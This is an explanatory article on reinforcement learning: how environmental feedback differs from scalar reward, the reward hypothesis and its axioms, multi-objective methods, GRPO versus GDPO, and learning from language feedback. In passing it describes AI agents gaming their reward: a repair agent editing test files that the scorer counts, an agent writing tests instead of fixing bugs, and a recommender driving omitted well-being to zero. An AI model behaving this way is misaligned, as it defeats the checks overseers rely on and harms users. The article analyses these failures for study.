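# Environmental feedback and scalar reward in agent learning

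## How does feedback from an environment differ from a reward score?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent receives a number, the scalar reward, that grades an action or a whole attempt, but it is not shown the right action. A training algorithm then changes the agent to make highly graded behaviour more frequent. Researchers developed the method on games and small control problems, and AI companies now use it to train language models that work as agents.

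The environment is everything the agent acts on. Environmental feedback is everything the environment returns, including observations, error messages, measurements and replies from people, whether or not anyone turns them into a score.

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair its software. The agent edits a file, and within a second or two the compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, prints a list of errors. The test suite finishes minutes later. If the repair broke something that the tests don't cover, users' complaints arrive over the following weeks. Some users who encounter the new fault leave without complaining, so the agent receives no information about their departure or the reason for it.

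### The loop and the update

At each step the environment is in some state, which for the repair agent includes the code, the load on the servers and whatever every user is doing at that moment. The agent doesn't see this state directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a cycle in which the agent gets an observation (here, the text on its terminal), which may be partial or noisy, and uses it to update its memory of the attempt so far. The agent's policy, a rule for choosing actions that is usually a neural network, gives each possible action a probability. The agent takes one of these actions, the state changes, and the agent gets a new observation. Much of the theory assumes that the observation reveals the whole state, which suits chess but not a product with users.

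The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, which favours speed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor also limits how far away a consequence can be and still matter. If the repair agent took one step a minute, a complaint three weeks later would be about 30,000 steps away, and 0.99 raised to that power is effectively zero.

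Training changes the policy's weights, the adjustable numbers θ inside the network. In a policy-gradient method the agent makes an attempt, and for each action a that it took in a situation s the algorithm applies

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability, and η is the step size. G is the return from that step onwards, and the baseline b is an estimate of the expected return from that situation. So an action becomes more likely if the return after it was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Subtracting b makes the update less noisy, and it introduces no bias as long as b doesn't depend on the action. This is because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to one, so b's contributions to the update average to zero.

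Group-relative training (GRPO), a common method for language models, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. Suppose the repair agent makes four attempts at one bug and only the first passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives the first attempt +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. It then makes the steps of the first attempt more likely and the steps of the others less likely. If all four attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the update would have been zero.

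The score alone determines the sign and size of these updates. The agent sees the compiler's messages as observations, and a good policy will use them to choose the next edit. But an attempt that failed because of one missing bracket and an attempt that wiped the customer database both scored 0, so both get −0.58.

### Three jobs for one number

People use reward to specify the goal, drive the agent's updates and give the agent information. Most presentations use a single number for all three purposes, and a lot of confusion about reward comes from mixing them up.

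*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that reward is expected to play two conflicting roles in human and animal minds. It has to be simple enough to work as an innate update signal, like the taste of sugar. It is also supposed to be what the creature is ultimately after, and people seem to be after truth or their children's happiness as well as sugar. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity of value, much as the image on the retina is evidence about distance, and that the mind pursues the quantity rather than the signal. Ordinary learning rules still converge on the right values if the signal is correct on average, but they fail if it misleads systematically, as the taste of sugar does when the hidden quantity is healthy eating.

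In artificial agents, an older experiment shows that the reward that states the goal may not be the best one for driving the agent's updates. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a simulated bird that hunts for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. The bird could see its own location and whether it was hungry, but it couldn't see a worm until it stood on one, and its observations didn't record which corridors it had just found empty. With a reward of 1 per worm eaten, which was exactly the designer's goal, it ate about one worm in 116,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate six per thousand steps. Sorg, Singh and Lewis then searched for the reward that led to the most worms eaten. The best one had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the bird had not tried recently in that spot. A bird with that reward ate about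 75 worms per thousand steps, compared with 115 for an ideal agent that kept track of where it had looked.

So the best reward to train on can be a poor description of what the designer wants. But this depends on the agent's limits. In a companion experiment where the bird could see the worm, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, no substitute reward did better than the designer's own goal. *Reward design* is now a field with its own notation for this distinction. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) writes R̄ for the original reward that comes with the environment and R̂ for the reward a designer constructs.

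People most often forget the job of informing the agent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a designer writes a reward function with particular training situations in mind, and proposes that the agent treat the function as an observation about what the designer wants, interpreted in that context. When the agent encounters terrain the designer never considered, it infers that the written reward gives little information about what the designer wants there, and it plans cautiously. For the repair agent, "all tests pass" is strong evidence of what the company wants from code that the tests exercise, but hardly any evidence of what it wants from a module without tests.

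### Who turns feedback into a reward

The textbook picture has the environment send two things after each action, a new state and a reward. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, draw it differently, and their version makes the rest of the subject easier to follow. The environment returns only an observation, and the reward is a function of what has happened:

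Rₜ₊₁ = r(Hₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

Hₜ is the history of earlier actions and observations, Aₜ is the latest action, and Oₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows it. For an agent that plays an arcade game, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the reward function r could compute the reward as the change in the displayed score since the last frame. This definition also covers the textbook version, in which the environment supplies the reward, because the environment can include the reward in the observation and r can copy it from there.

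Reducing an environment's reply to r can discard much of its information. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes a method for language-model agents that includes a rule for scoring replies in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent operates by text. The rule gives −1 if the reply contains a phrase from one list, such as "Nothing happens". Otherwise, it gives +1 if the reply contains a phrase from a second list, such as "You open" or "You pick up", and 0 if it doesn't. The rule takes little compute and is easy to inspect, and the method uses it only as an auxiliary signal. But the score leaves out which object the agent picked up, even though the reply names it, so an agent that needed a mug would earn +1 for picking up a fork.

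A person chooses the reward r, or chooses the process that produces it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines when one summed number can express a goal, gives the designer a stream of observations separate from the agent's and defines reward on the designer's stream. The designer may have information the agent lacks, such as the repair company's sales figures, and may also miss things the agent observes. For example, if the scoring program counts passed tests and the agent has edited the test files, only the agent's own history contains the edit.

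The choice of r also doesn't settle what the designer wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for the designer's real preferences over outcomes and r̂ for the function that the agent optimises. Real preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so r̂ is a measurable proxy for them. For the repair agent, r̂ might be the share of tests passed, while r* depends on whether the software works and customers stay. The company could move r̂ closer to r* by computing it from crash rates in live use. That would make r̂ a grounded reward, the kind based on measured consequences that David Silver and Richard Sutton recommend, but the company would have to wait for crash data before it could compute the reward.

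### Four ways feedback departs from a label

Delay is the time, or the number of the agent's steps, between an action and the feedback it causes. It causes trouble mostly because the agent keeps acting in the meantime. By the time a complaint arrives, the repair agent has made hundreds of other edits, and working out which edit caused the complaint is the problem of credit assignment.

Feedback is multidimensional when it has several parts and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. For example, a patch can make a program faster but increase its memory use. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* describes the formal version, in which the reward is a vector with one element for each objective. Ordinary algorithms need a single number, so somebody has to combine the elements first, for instance by a weighted sum,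 in a step called scalarisation.

Stochasticity means that the same action in the same state can bring different feedback. Murphy's model includes one random term when the state changes and another when the agent observes the result. For example, a server might fail under an unlucky burst of traffic, or a test might report failure because its own network connection dropped. The agent may be unable to distinguish these cases using the output alone, but the company should care about the difference, since only the server's failure hurts anyone.

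Feedback is opaque when it hides the reward or its causes from the agent, or hides the agent's conduct from whoever does the scoring. Opacity is easy to mistake for noise, but collecting more of the same feedback doesn't remove it. If you run an unreliable test twenty times, the average settles down, but another twenty months of reading complaints will never include the users who don't complain.

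Opaque feedback can also be mistaken for delayed feedback. Su (2026), in *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements*, considers an agent that has no reward function and must look for feedback in the changes that follow its actions. Su notes that if the agent detects no change, the action may have had no observable effect under the present conditions, or the feedback may be late or masked. Ten quiet days after a repair are consistent with any of these explanations. Su proposes that the agent watch for longer or over a wider area, or change one factor and compare the results.

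These four properties vary separately, and none of them is unique to rich verbal feedback. *GCAM-Gym* (2026), a climate-policy benchmark, has a setting that changes almost nothing except delay. A wrapper around the simulator holds back each observation and reward by one decision step, while the simulator, episode length and scalar objective stay the same. The one exception is that the wrapper adds any pending reward to the final one when an episode ends, so the agent receives the last two rewards as a single sum. Some of the competing systems choose all their actions before an episode starts, so a delay within the episode can't change what they do in it. The benchmark also records cost and final temperature separately, so an analyst can see both dimensions, which a system's single score doesn't show.

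A single number can also be unreliable. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault) lists sensor error, an adversary and the subjectivity of human raters among the causes of corrupted rewards in realistic settings. A reward can be late, noisy and partly hidden and still be a scalar. In the simplest textbook problems, the reward is a single number that is immediate, exact and fully visible. Other signals can differ from it in any of these four respects, and the repair agent's signals do so to varying degrees.

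| Signal | Delay | Parts | Chance | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised reward label | None | One number | None | Nothing |
| Compiler messages | Seconds | File, line and type of each error | Almost none | How the program behaves when it runs |
| Test results | Minutes | One result per test | Some, where tests depend on timing or a network | Behaviour that no test covers |
| User complaints | Weeks | Crashes, speed, lost data and more, in free text | High: it depends on who meets the fault and who bothers to write | Which edit caused the trouble |
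| Silent departures | No signal ever arrives | Unknown | High | The departure and the reason for it |

Where a signal falls on these axes depends partly on what the company measures. The company could count how many users log in each week and pass that count to the agent. Users who left silently would then show up as a dip in the count, but the count would be late and very noisy, and it wouldn't show why they left.

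## What is lost when several kinds of outcome are reduced to one number?

The repair agent's patches affect speed, memory use and crashes, and a designer has to combine these into one reward before training starts. According to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, every goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, so combining the outcomes loses nothing essential. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the stronger claim that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward.

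The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a designer can express as a reward, while Silver and colleagues discuss the abilities an agent will develop by pursuing one. The hypothesis needs to be considered first, because pursuing a reward produces the right behaviour only if some reward expresses the right goal.

### When one number is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives exact conditions under which Sutton is right. It treats a goal as the designer's ranking of histories, which are complete records of what happened, and of gambles between histories, since nobody can be sure which history a policy will produce. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the designer does. The paper proves that such a reward exists if and only if the designer's ranking obeys five axioms.

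Four of these conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, either one is better or they are equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that this excludes anyone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared. Transitivity rules out cycles, so a designer who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

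Independence requires that mixing the same alternative into two options not change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. An ordinary kind of goal can break this rule. Suppose the repair company wants the largest gain in speed, subject to an average of at most one crash a day. A cautious patch gains 5 points of speed and causes one crash a day. A fast patch gains 10 points and causes two crashes, so the company rejects it. Now suppose the company flips a coin to decide whether to ship a patch at all. A coin flip between the cautious patch and no patch averages 2.5 points and half a crash. A coin flip between the fast patch and no patch averages 5 points and one crash, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers the fast patch. This reversal could not happen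 if the company instead deducted a fixed number of points for each crash.

The continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If a company would refuse any chance of losing customers' data, however small, for any gain in speed, no such gamble exists and its preferences violate the axiom.

These four axioms already guarantee a utility u, a number for each whole history whose average ranks all the gambles correctly. The designer could then pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which u has just changed. But computing that change may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible, meaning one that depends only on the latest step. It says that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures must not change which is better, and must multiply the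 gap between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends on the step alone. Gambles give "gap" a meaning here. A beats B by as much as C beats D if an even gamble on A or D is exactly as good as an even gamble on B or C. With all five axioms, the utility of a step t followed by a future h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the ordinary return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The paper comes with a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

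So the theorem neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's claim. It replaces a vague question about numbers with a definite test for goals, which some reasonable goals fail.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, which I'll call left and right.

 The agent passes through each state once, and two behaviours are acceptable: left then right, or right then left. Write x for the rewards available in the first state and y for those in the second, after discounting. To make both acceptable behaviours optimal, the designer needs

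x(left) + y(right) = x(right) + y(left) = M

where M is the highest total available. But the totals for left-left and right-right then add up to 2M as well. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the unacceptable behaviours are optimal too. A coding agent that may indent two files with tabs or with spaces, as long as it treats both files alike, poses the same problem.

The designer can avoid this by adding the agent's first choice to the state, so that a reward in the second state can depend on it. Without such additions, the problem is common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check, for each set, whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies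 became less alike.

An agent also needs memory for some kinds of caution. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the odds are even, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the number it did not receive gives a total of exactly 1 every time. A designer who deducts more than 2 points from the average total per unit of variance will prefer the steady total, but the agent can only achieve it by remembering which number it received.

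### The case for keeping outcomes apart

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver's group in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They note that a self-driving car has to weigh travel time and energy against harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. If these are combined in a weighted sum, some compromises can't be reached with any choice of weights. No scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain in safety outranks any gain in speed. They also worry about agents that maximise a single reward. Silver's group had imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make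 paperclips.

The objection about compromises has a good answer, because a designer is not limited to weighted combinations, which Silver's group mentions as one thing a scalar can represent. For any fixed trade-off that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the designer can compute the utility of a whole attempt and give it as a single reward at the end. A lexicographic ordering is an exception because it violates the continuity axiom, but if the agent has finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough weight on safety ranks them in the same order.

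The answer only works if somebody has fixed the trade-off in advance. If the repair company decides next year that memory matters more than speed, an agent that learned only a combined score has to learn again, because it has no record of how much memory each kind of patch used. An agent that learned the outcomes separately can apply the new trade-off immediately. Vamplew and colleagues add that such an agent can tell its overseers which trade-off it made. It could also hand over a decision when it is unsure which trade-off they want, for instance when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory and nobody has specified how to weigh the parrot's safety against production.

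Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, since a scalar is just a vector of length one. I think this disagreement matters less than whether the designer knows the right trade-off between objectives before training, and in most real projects nobody does.

### What a weighted sum selects

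Suppose the repair agent can ship one of three patches, and the company scores each by how much it helps phone users and desktop users. The phone patch scores (1, 0), the desktop patch (0, 1) and the shared patch (0.4, 0.4). If the weight on phone users is w and the weight on desktop users is 1 − w, the weighted sums are

phone: w  desktop: 1 − w  shared: 0.4

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the shared patch. With equal weights, an agent that starts by choosing each patch a third of the time earns 0.467 on average. The shared patch earns 0.067 less than that, so a policy-gradient update makes the agent choose it less often, and by the end of training the agent chooses the phone patch, the desktop patch or some mixture of the two.

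A company that cares about its worse-served users would disagree. If it defines utility as the smaller of the two scores, the phone and desktop patches each have a utility of 0 and the shared patch has a utility of 0.4. All three patches lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which any gain on one outcome requires a loss on another. But the shared patch lies below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so no weighted sum of the scores would select it. A shared patch that scored (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it.

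Suppose the agent flips a coin to choose between the phone patch and the desktop patch. The average outcome is (0.5, 0.5), and its utility is the smaller component, 0.5, so the coin flip beats the shared patch on this measure. But whichever patch the coin picks, one group of users gets nothing, so the average utility is 0. Researchers call the first measure, the utility of the average outcome, the "scalarised expected return", and the second, the average utility, the "expected scalarised return". *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* illustrates the difference with a commuter, who can put up with a rare slow day if the route is quick on average, and a patient, who cares about the result of their own treatment, not the average patient's. The repair company should flip the coin if it ships hundreds of patches a year and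 looks only at yearly totals, but it should choose the shared patch if it ships only one.

If the agent's reward at the end of each attempt were the smaller score, it would choose the shared patch. A scalar reward therefore works when the goal is to maximize average utility, but not the utility of the average scores. Both sides of the coin would earn a reward of 0, so the coin flip would also average 0. Ranking the coin flip above the shared patch, and the shared patch above each of the others, violates the independence axiom.

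The timing of the reward also matters. If the agent helps only phone users on Monday and only desktop users on Tuesday, the smaller score is 0 on both days, but the smaller of the two-day totals is 1. To base the reward on the totals, the designer has to hold it back until the end, or the agent has to keep running totals.

### Agents that keep several totals

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a vector of rewards and a utility function for comparing vectors. A common design extends Q-learning, a value-based method in which the agent estimates the future return of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. In the multi-objective version, each estimate is a vector, and the agent uses the utility function to choose between actions.

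*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* shows how an agent that must balance success against speed can learn the wrong plan when chance affects what happens next. In its test problem, Space Traders, an agent carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The goal is to find the fastest plan that succeeds on at least 88% of trips. The best plan is to take the direct route out and the slow route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. The basic learner ended with that plan in only one of 20 training runs. In 13 runs it took the slow route out and the direct route back, which is just as reliable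 but takes 19.9 units.

The main failure occurs because the agent decides at planet B using only what it knows there. The direct route home exceeds the 88% threshold and is faster than the slow route, so the agent takes it. But two direct legs succeed only 81% of the time, so the agent then has to take the slow route out. To do better, it would have to take account of the trips that never reached planet B. Noise in the estimates explains some of the variety between runs, but all 20 runs still ended with the slower plan when the learning rate was reduced to zero during training, which steadied the estimates.

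The researchers tried three remedies, all with the shrinking learning rate. Giving the agent −1 on the success score for each failed trip led to the best plan in all 20 runs, but adding one intermediate state to the outward journey made the agent fail again. Giving the agent statistics about all trips also worked in all 20 runs, until the researchers swapped the time costs of the two legs. Making the agent commit to a whole plan before departure worked in all but one run across all the variants. But the number of possible plans grows quickly with the size of the problem, from nine in Space Traders to 59,049 in a problem with ten states and three actions.

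The tests covered only Q-learning on a tiny problem with one utility function, chosen because it is sensitive to errors. Policy-gradient methods adjust the whole policy at once instead of deciding state by state as Q-learning does, so the paper suggests trying them next.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show that many agents with non-linear utilities still need their rewards after training to update their running totals, whereas an ordinary agent with a fixed policy does not. In their example, an agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses between the same two rewards. Its utility is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that knows which reward it received first can choose the other and get a utility of 4 every time, while one that doesn't know chooses wrong half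 the time and averages 2.

This is a practical problem for robots, since engineers often measure rewards in training with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras that aren't available afterwards. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. But in the example, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), and the agent would again average 2. If the agent could also choose a guaranteed (3, 3), it should take that instead. So engineers who know that the real rewards won't be available later should train the agent on the predicted ones from the start. The problem disappears when the agent always reaches a given state with the same reward totals, as in an environment without chance.

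### Summed rewards in language models

Developers who train language models often want an answer that is correct, short and in the right format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually add up the rewards for these qualities and apply GRPO to the total. The paper shows that GRPO then discards information that the total still contained.

When GRPO adds several rewards into one total, an attempt that meets two requirements can get the same training signal as an attempt that meets only one. For example, suppose two attempts at a task are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives the attempts −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so GRPO gives the same two values. GDPO normalises each reward separately within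 the group and then adds the results. Finally, it rescales these sums across the whole training batch, a step the table leaves out.

| Totals of the two attempts | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Normalising each reward separately also deals with differences of scale. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns symbolic music into programs, notes that a reward with high variance can dominate a sum even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

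GDPO doesn't recover everything that is lost when rewards are added together. Suppose three attempts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO makes no update. With equal weights, GDPO makes no update either, because the second reward is exactly 1 minus the first and the normalised scores cancel, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would still give a useful signal in this example.

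In the experiments, GDPO usually did slightly better than GRPO. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of replies in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates (0, 1) from (0, 2), but when the researchers tried this, no replies had the correct format.

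On mathematics problems, models earned rewards for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Before training, another 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, and 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. Training with GRPO cut that share to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. Training with GDPO cut it to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other tests with larger models. No model in the study had more than 7 billion parameters.

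In the study, models learned to write short answers within about 100 steps with both methods, and correctness dropped meanwhile because brevity is easier to learn. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. So when one objective is much easier than another, the weights a designer sets are a poor guide to the priorities the model learns.

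Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overruns rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The reward is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and length, because a short answer earns nothing if it is wrong. A long correct answer still earns the reward for correctness.

### Outcomes left out of the number

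Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine what happens when the designer leaves some outcomes out of the reward entirely. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four quantities. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

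The best arrangement sets all four quantities to 5, for a total of 20. A system that starts there and maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement, raises each of those to 7.07 and lets diversity and well-being fall to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1. From a different starting point, the true total can rise for a while before it falls, so early results can look encouraging.

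In this example the damage stops at 14.1. The general theorem gives conditions under which it continues until every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. It assumes that the designer values every attribute of the world, that more of any attribute uses up some limited resource, and that the proxy increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. It also assumes that the agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can get, and that the world settles into a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state, the agent could lower it a little further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

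A low minimum needn't be a catastrophe, so a second result deals with the designer's utility. Optimising the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that pushing any attribute far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet this condition, since each further gain in revenue is worth less while the agent keeps diverting resources from well-being to achieve it.

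The assumption of complete optimisation is strong, because a weak agent, or one that its operators stop early, may never get past the stage where everybody benefits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* therefore lists the paper among works that discuss limiting an agent's optimising power. The result also depends on competition for resources. If the repair agent could make the program faster without making it less reliable, leaving reliability out of the reward would do less harm.

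Designers can also include too much in the number. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding a useful intermediate step even slightly, as if it were valuable in itself, can cause severe misalignment. In its main example, the final goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long stretch in a low-reward state. If the proxy reward is M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate goal, the agent gets more reward by never leaving. If it could reach the final goal only once every 100 steps, it would average about M/100 per step, a fifth of what it would get by staying. Similarly, if a company rewards its repair agent a little for each test it writes, as well as for each bug it fixes, the agent could keep writing tests instead of fixing bugs.

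Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for attributes omitted from the proxy. The first is to have the agent hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that gains in the proxy are real gains. This is hard to arrange when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is for the designer to keep revising the proxy so that each version includes the attributes in which a little more of the limited resource would do the most good. The recommendation company would start with revenue if revenue was low, and switch to well-being once well-being became scarcer. Utility then improves at every stage until the most valuable attributes are equally worth improving. This guarantee requires that the agent sacrifice omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy, and that it change the world slowly enough for the designer to revise the proxy in time.

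## How much faster can an agent learn from informative feedback than from a score?

A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still be slow to learn from. Suppose the repair agent must fix a bug in five steps with ten options at each, and only one of the 100,000 possible sequences works. If the agent learns only that an attempt failed, it can rule out only that sequence. If it also learns that its first mistake was at step 3, it knows that its choices at steps 1 and 2 were right and its choice at step 3 was wrong, which leaves 900 possible sequences.

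### Learning when the reward is hidden

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much difference such information can make. In their model, an agent acts, reads feedback in words and tries again. Each action also earns a reward that the agent never sees. The researchers use it only to compute regret, the reward the agent loses while learning by not always taking the best action.

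The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the task. Each is a text that determines the reward and feedback every action would bring. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might be that the user likes fantasy films made since 2000. After each action, a hypothesis verifier checks the hypotheses, not the action, against the feedback. It gives each hypothesis a penalty of 0 if it is consistent with the feedback and up to 1 if it isn't. If an agent bets on heads and gets the reply "match", the verifier rules out the hypothesis that the coin never lands heads, but not the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

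The theory's three main assumptions are that the agent can work out the reward for each action under a given hypothesis, that it can use the verifier to interpret the feedback, and that the feedback is unbiased. Unbiased means that, on average, no false hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one. Occasional errors do no lasting harm under this condition, but a compiler that always reported the wrong file would violate it.

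Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the number of attempts that can still teach the agent something new about the rewards. Formally, it is the length of the longest list of actions where, for each action, two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on all earlier actions in the list but disagree about that action's reward. For a problem with L steps and n options at each, the dimension depends on the feedback as follows:

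| Feedback after each attempt | Order of the dimension | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | nᴸ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | nL | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, but simple counting gives similar results. An agent that learns where it made its first mistake can work out the five steps one at a time, with at most nine failures on each, or 45 in total. If it also learns the correction, it fails at most five times.

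Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that conflict with the feedback. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Over T attempts, its regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, with a further factor for the variety of hypotheses. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more reward than the same model acting on a single hypothesis. Both agents used feedback, so the experiment didn't compare feedback with a score.

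The dimension can also overstate the difficulty. If the feedback identifies the best action but contains no information about the rewards, the dimension is infinite, yet the agent needs only one attempt to find that action.

Pass or fail is about the least informative score a designer could choose. If the scoring program instead gave one point for each correct step before the first mistake, that single number would contain the same information as the position of the first wrong step. So the saving in the table comes from the information, regardless of whether it arrives in words. But the agent also needs a way to use that information. An agent that reasons about a score of 2 can conclude that its first two steps were right, whereas a policy-gradient update applies the same score to all five steps.

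### What a single number can carry

In 2013 Petar Kormushev and Darwin Caldwell ran an early controlled comparison in which two algorithms learned to hit a target by adjusting their aim. One used reinforcement learning and received a scalar reward for each shot. The other received multidimensional feedback on where the shot had landed and used linear regression to correct its aim. In simulation the second algorithm converged about ten times faster, and an experiment with a humanoid robot supported the result. A learner told only that its shot landed 10 cm from the target can't tell which way to correct, while "8 cm left and 6 cm low" gives it both the direction and the distance. Because the algorithms also used different learning methods, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the additional information.

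A learner that remembers its shots can learn more from the distance. If it knows how each change of aim moves the shot, three distances are usually enough to locate the target, because circles drawn around the three shots with those distances as radii meet at only one point. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies that work this way. The policy's only inputs are its past rewards and actions, so the reward replaces the camera image or position reading an agent would normally receive.

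In their simplest task, the agent moves a point towards a target, and the reward rises as the distance shrinks. On a line, the agent can take a step and see whether the reward goes up. On a plane, it needs at least two exploratory moves before it can head straight for the target. A policy that couldn't see its position earned 98.7% of the best possible reward in one dimension, 95.9% in three, and only 57.2% in six. A policy that could see its position still earned 99.1% in six dimensions. Byrd and colleagues expect the error in the inferred position to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when the history has a fixed length.

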